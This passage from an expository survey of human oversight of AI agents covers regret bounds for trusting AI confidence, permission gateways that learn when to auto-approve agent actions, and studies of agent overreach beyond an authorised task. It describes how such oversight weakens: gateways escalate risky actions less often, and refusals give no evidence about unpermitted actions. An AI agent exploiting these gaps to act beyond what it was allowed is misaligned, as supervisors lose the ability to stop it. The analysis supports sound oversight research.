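
The overseer could instead learn for herself how much weight to give the AI's stated confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study this for yes-or-no decisions. If she distinguishes m levels of her own confidence and the AI reports n levels, her regret over H decisions is at least of order √(mnH) in the worst case, because she may have to learn every combination separately. The task is easier if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that the chance of a "yes" outcome never falls when both rise. She then has to learn only how confident the AI must be, at each level of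 her own confidence, before she says yes. This reduces regret to order √(mH ln H). With 5 human levels, 100 AI levels and 10,000 decisions, these expressions come to about 2,200 and 680, ignoring constants. In experiments on data from two studies with human participants, assuming alignment still helped when the alignment was only approximate.

This result requires the overseer to find out the right answer whatever she decides. That is realistic for a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics before a laboratory culture is ready, because the culture will show whether she was right either way. It is much less realistic for an overseer who blocks an action, since she usually doesn't find out what it would have done.

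### Learning where to stop asking

Users of current software agents often widen the approved set in large steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes session-wide permissions in GitHub's Copilot CLI and the "always allow" option in Claude Code, which replace many later decisions with one. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a more gradual method, in which software learns from the supervisor's individual decisions what to approve automatically and what to escalate.

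The software, called a gateway, checks each action before the agent carries it out and estimates the probability that the supervisor would approve. Above an upper threshold it allows the action, below a lower one it blocks it, and in between it asks. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, the kind of model that SafeOpt uses, fitted to her past approvals and refusals. If an action's acceptability score has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the estimated probability of approval is

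Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a score of 2 and no uncertainty, this is 0.98. With the same score and σ = 2, it is only 0.81. If the upper threshold is 0.95, the gateway allows the first action and asks about the second.

Decisions also carry over to similar actions. If the supervisor lets the agent write files in one folder, the gateway becomes more likely to allow it in a neighbouring folder. If she refuses a command that deletes a database table, the gateway becomes less likely to allow one that empties the table. A tool with no history starts in the middle range, so the gateway asks the supervisor. Recent decisions count for more than old ones because people's tolerance for risk changes.

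Ou does not prove a limit on how often the gateway will allow an action the supervisor would refuse. The only test was a simulation with an artificial supervisor, 18 tools and 1,500 decisions, repeated with six random seeds. In the validation phase, the gateway decided 68% of actions itself, with 97.3% accuracy and a false-allow rate of 2.4%. Over the validation and test phases, it asked 508 questions, compared with 940 if it had escalated everything. A version that learned about each tool separately was right only about 70% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from generalising across similar actions.

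These figures measure agreement with the supervisor, not whether the actions were safe. A gateway that learned from the warehouse operator would learn to allow the grasp, because she approves it. It would then escalate the grasp less often, giving her fewer chances to stop it. The gateway therefore needs audits of outcomes as well as approvals, for the same reason that Ghasemi and Crowley's learner does.

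An approval or refusal can also be hard to interpret. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes what a task authorises from what a user prefers. A user who has requested an airport ride has authorised the booking, but may still want the agent to ask first. If she refuses when asked, she may only be unhappy with the price, and the gateway would be wrong to conclude that bookings are dangerous. The study compares approval of every action, review by a model, and standing rules that users write in advance. The reviewing model escalated all seven actions that went beyond the task and three others, and allowed the remaining eight.

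In the simulation, the gateway was slightly less accurate when it asked questions because it was unsure than when it asked the same number at random (76.5% against 78.4%), even though asking when unsure should make each question informative. The difference is small and varied between runs. Ou's explanation is that the gateway never asks again about actions it has become confident about, so it doesn't find out if the supervisor changes her mind about one of them. Asking about those actions occasionally would be a simple remedy, though Ou leaves better rules for choosing questions to future work.

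### Actions that nobody has permitted

Under any ban, an action that has never been permitted yields no evidence about its effects. Asking the supervisor more often doesn't solve this problem, because her answers reveal only her opinion of the action. Suppose a simple gateway estimates the chance of approval by Laplace's rule and blocks anything below 5%. The learner keeps proposing C and the clinician keeps refusing. After 19 refusals, the estimate is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the gateway starts blocking C without asking her. The ban has become firmer because of her repeated refusals, without any new evidence of what C does for patients.

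The other methods have the same gap. In Tong's model, a round in which the operator halts the grasp produces no outcome. Ghasemi and Crowley's audits check only the action the learner took. Ou's gateway can generalise to actions it has never queried the supervisor about, and in the simulation it was right about one such case 98.7% of the time. But it was predicting approval, and the simulated supervisor's decisions depended largely on risk attributes the gateway had access to. Nothing comparable links C's risk of kidney damage to the clinician's past approvals of A and B.

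A hospital could build a trial of C into its approval rule, rather than run one separately, by giving C to a randomly chosen 1% of patients under close supervision. The earlier calculation for kidney damage requires 299 patients on C, so the hospital would have to treat about 30,000 patients in all. If it gave C to 10% of patients, it would need to treat only about 3,000. But if the damage took a year to appear, this faster trial could expose all 299 patients before anyone saw the first case.
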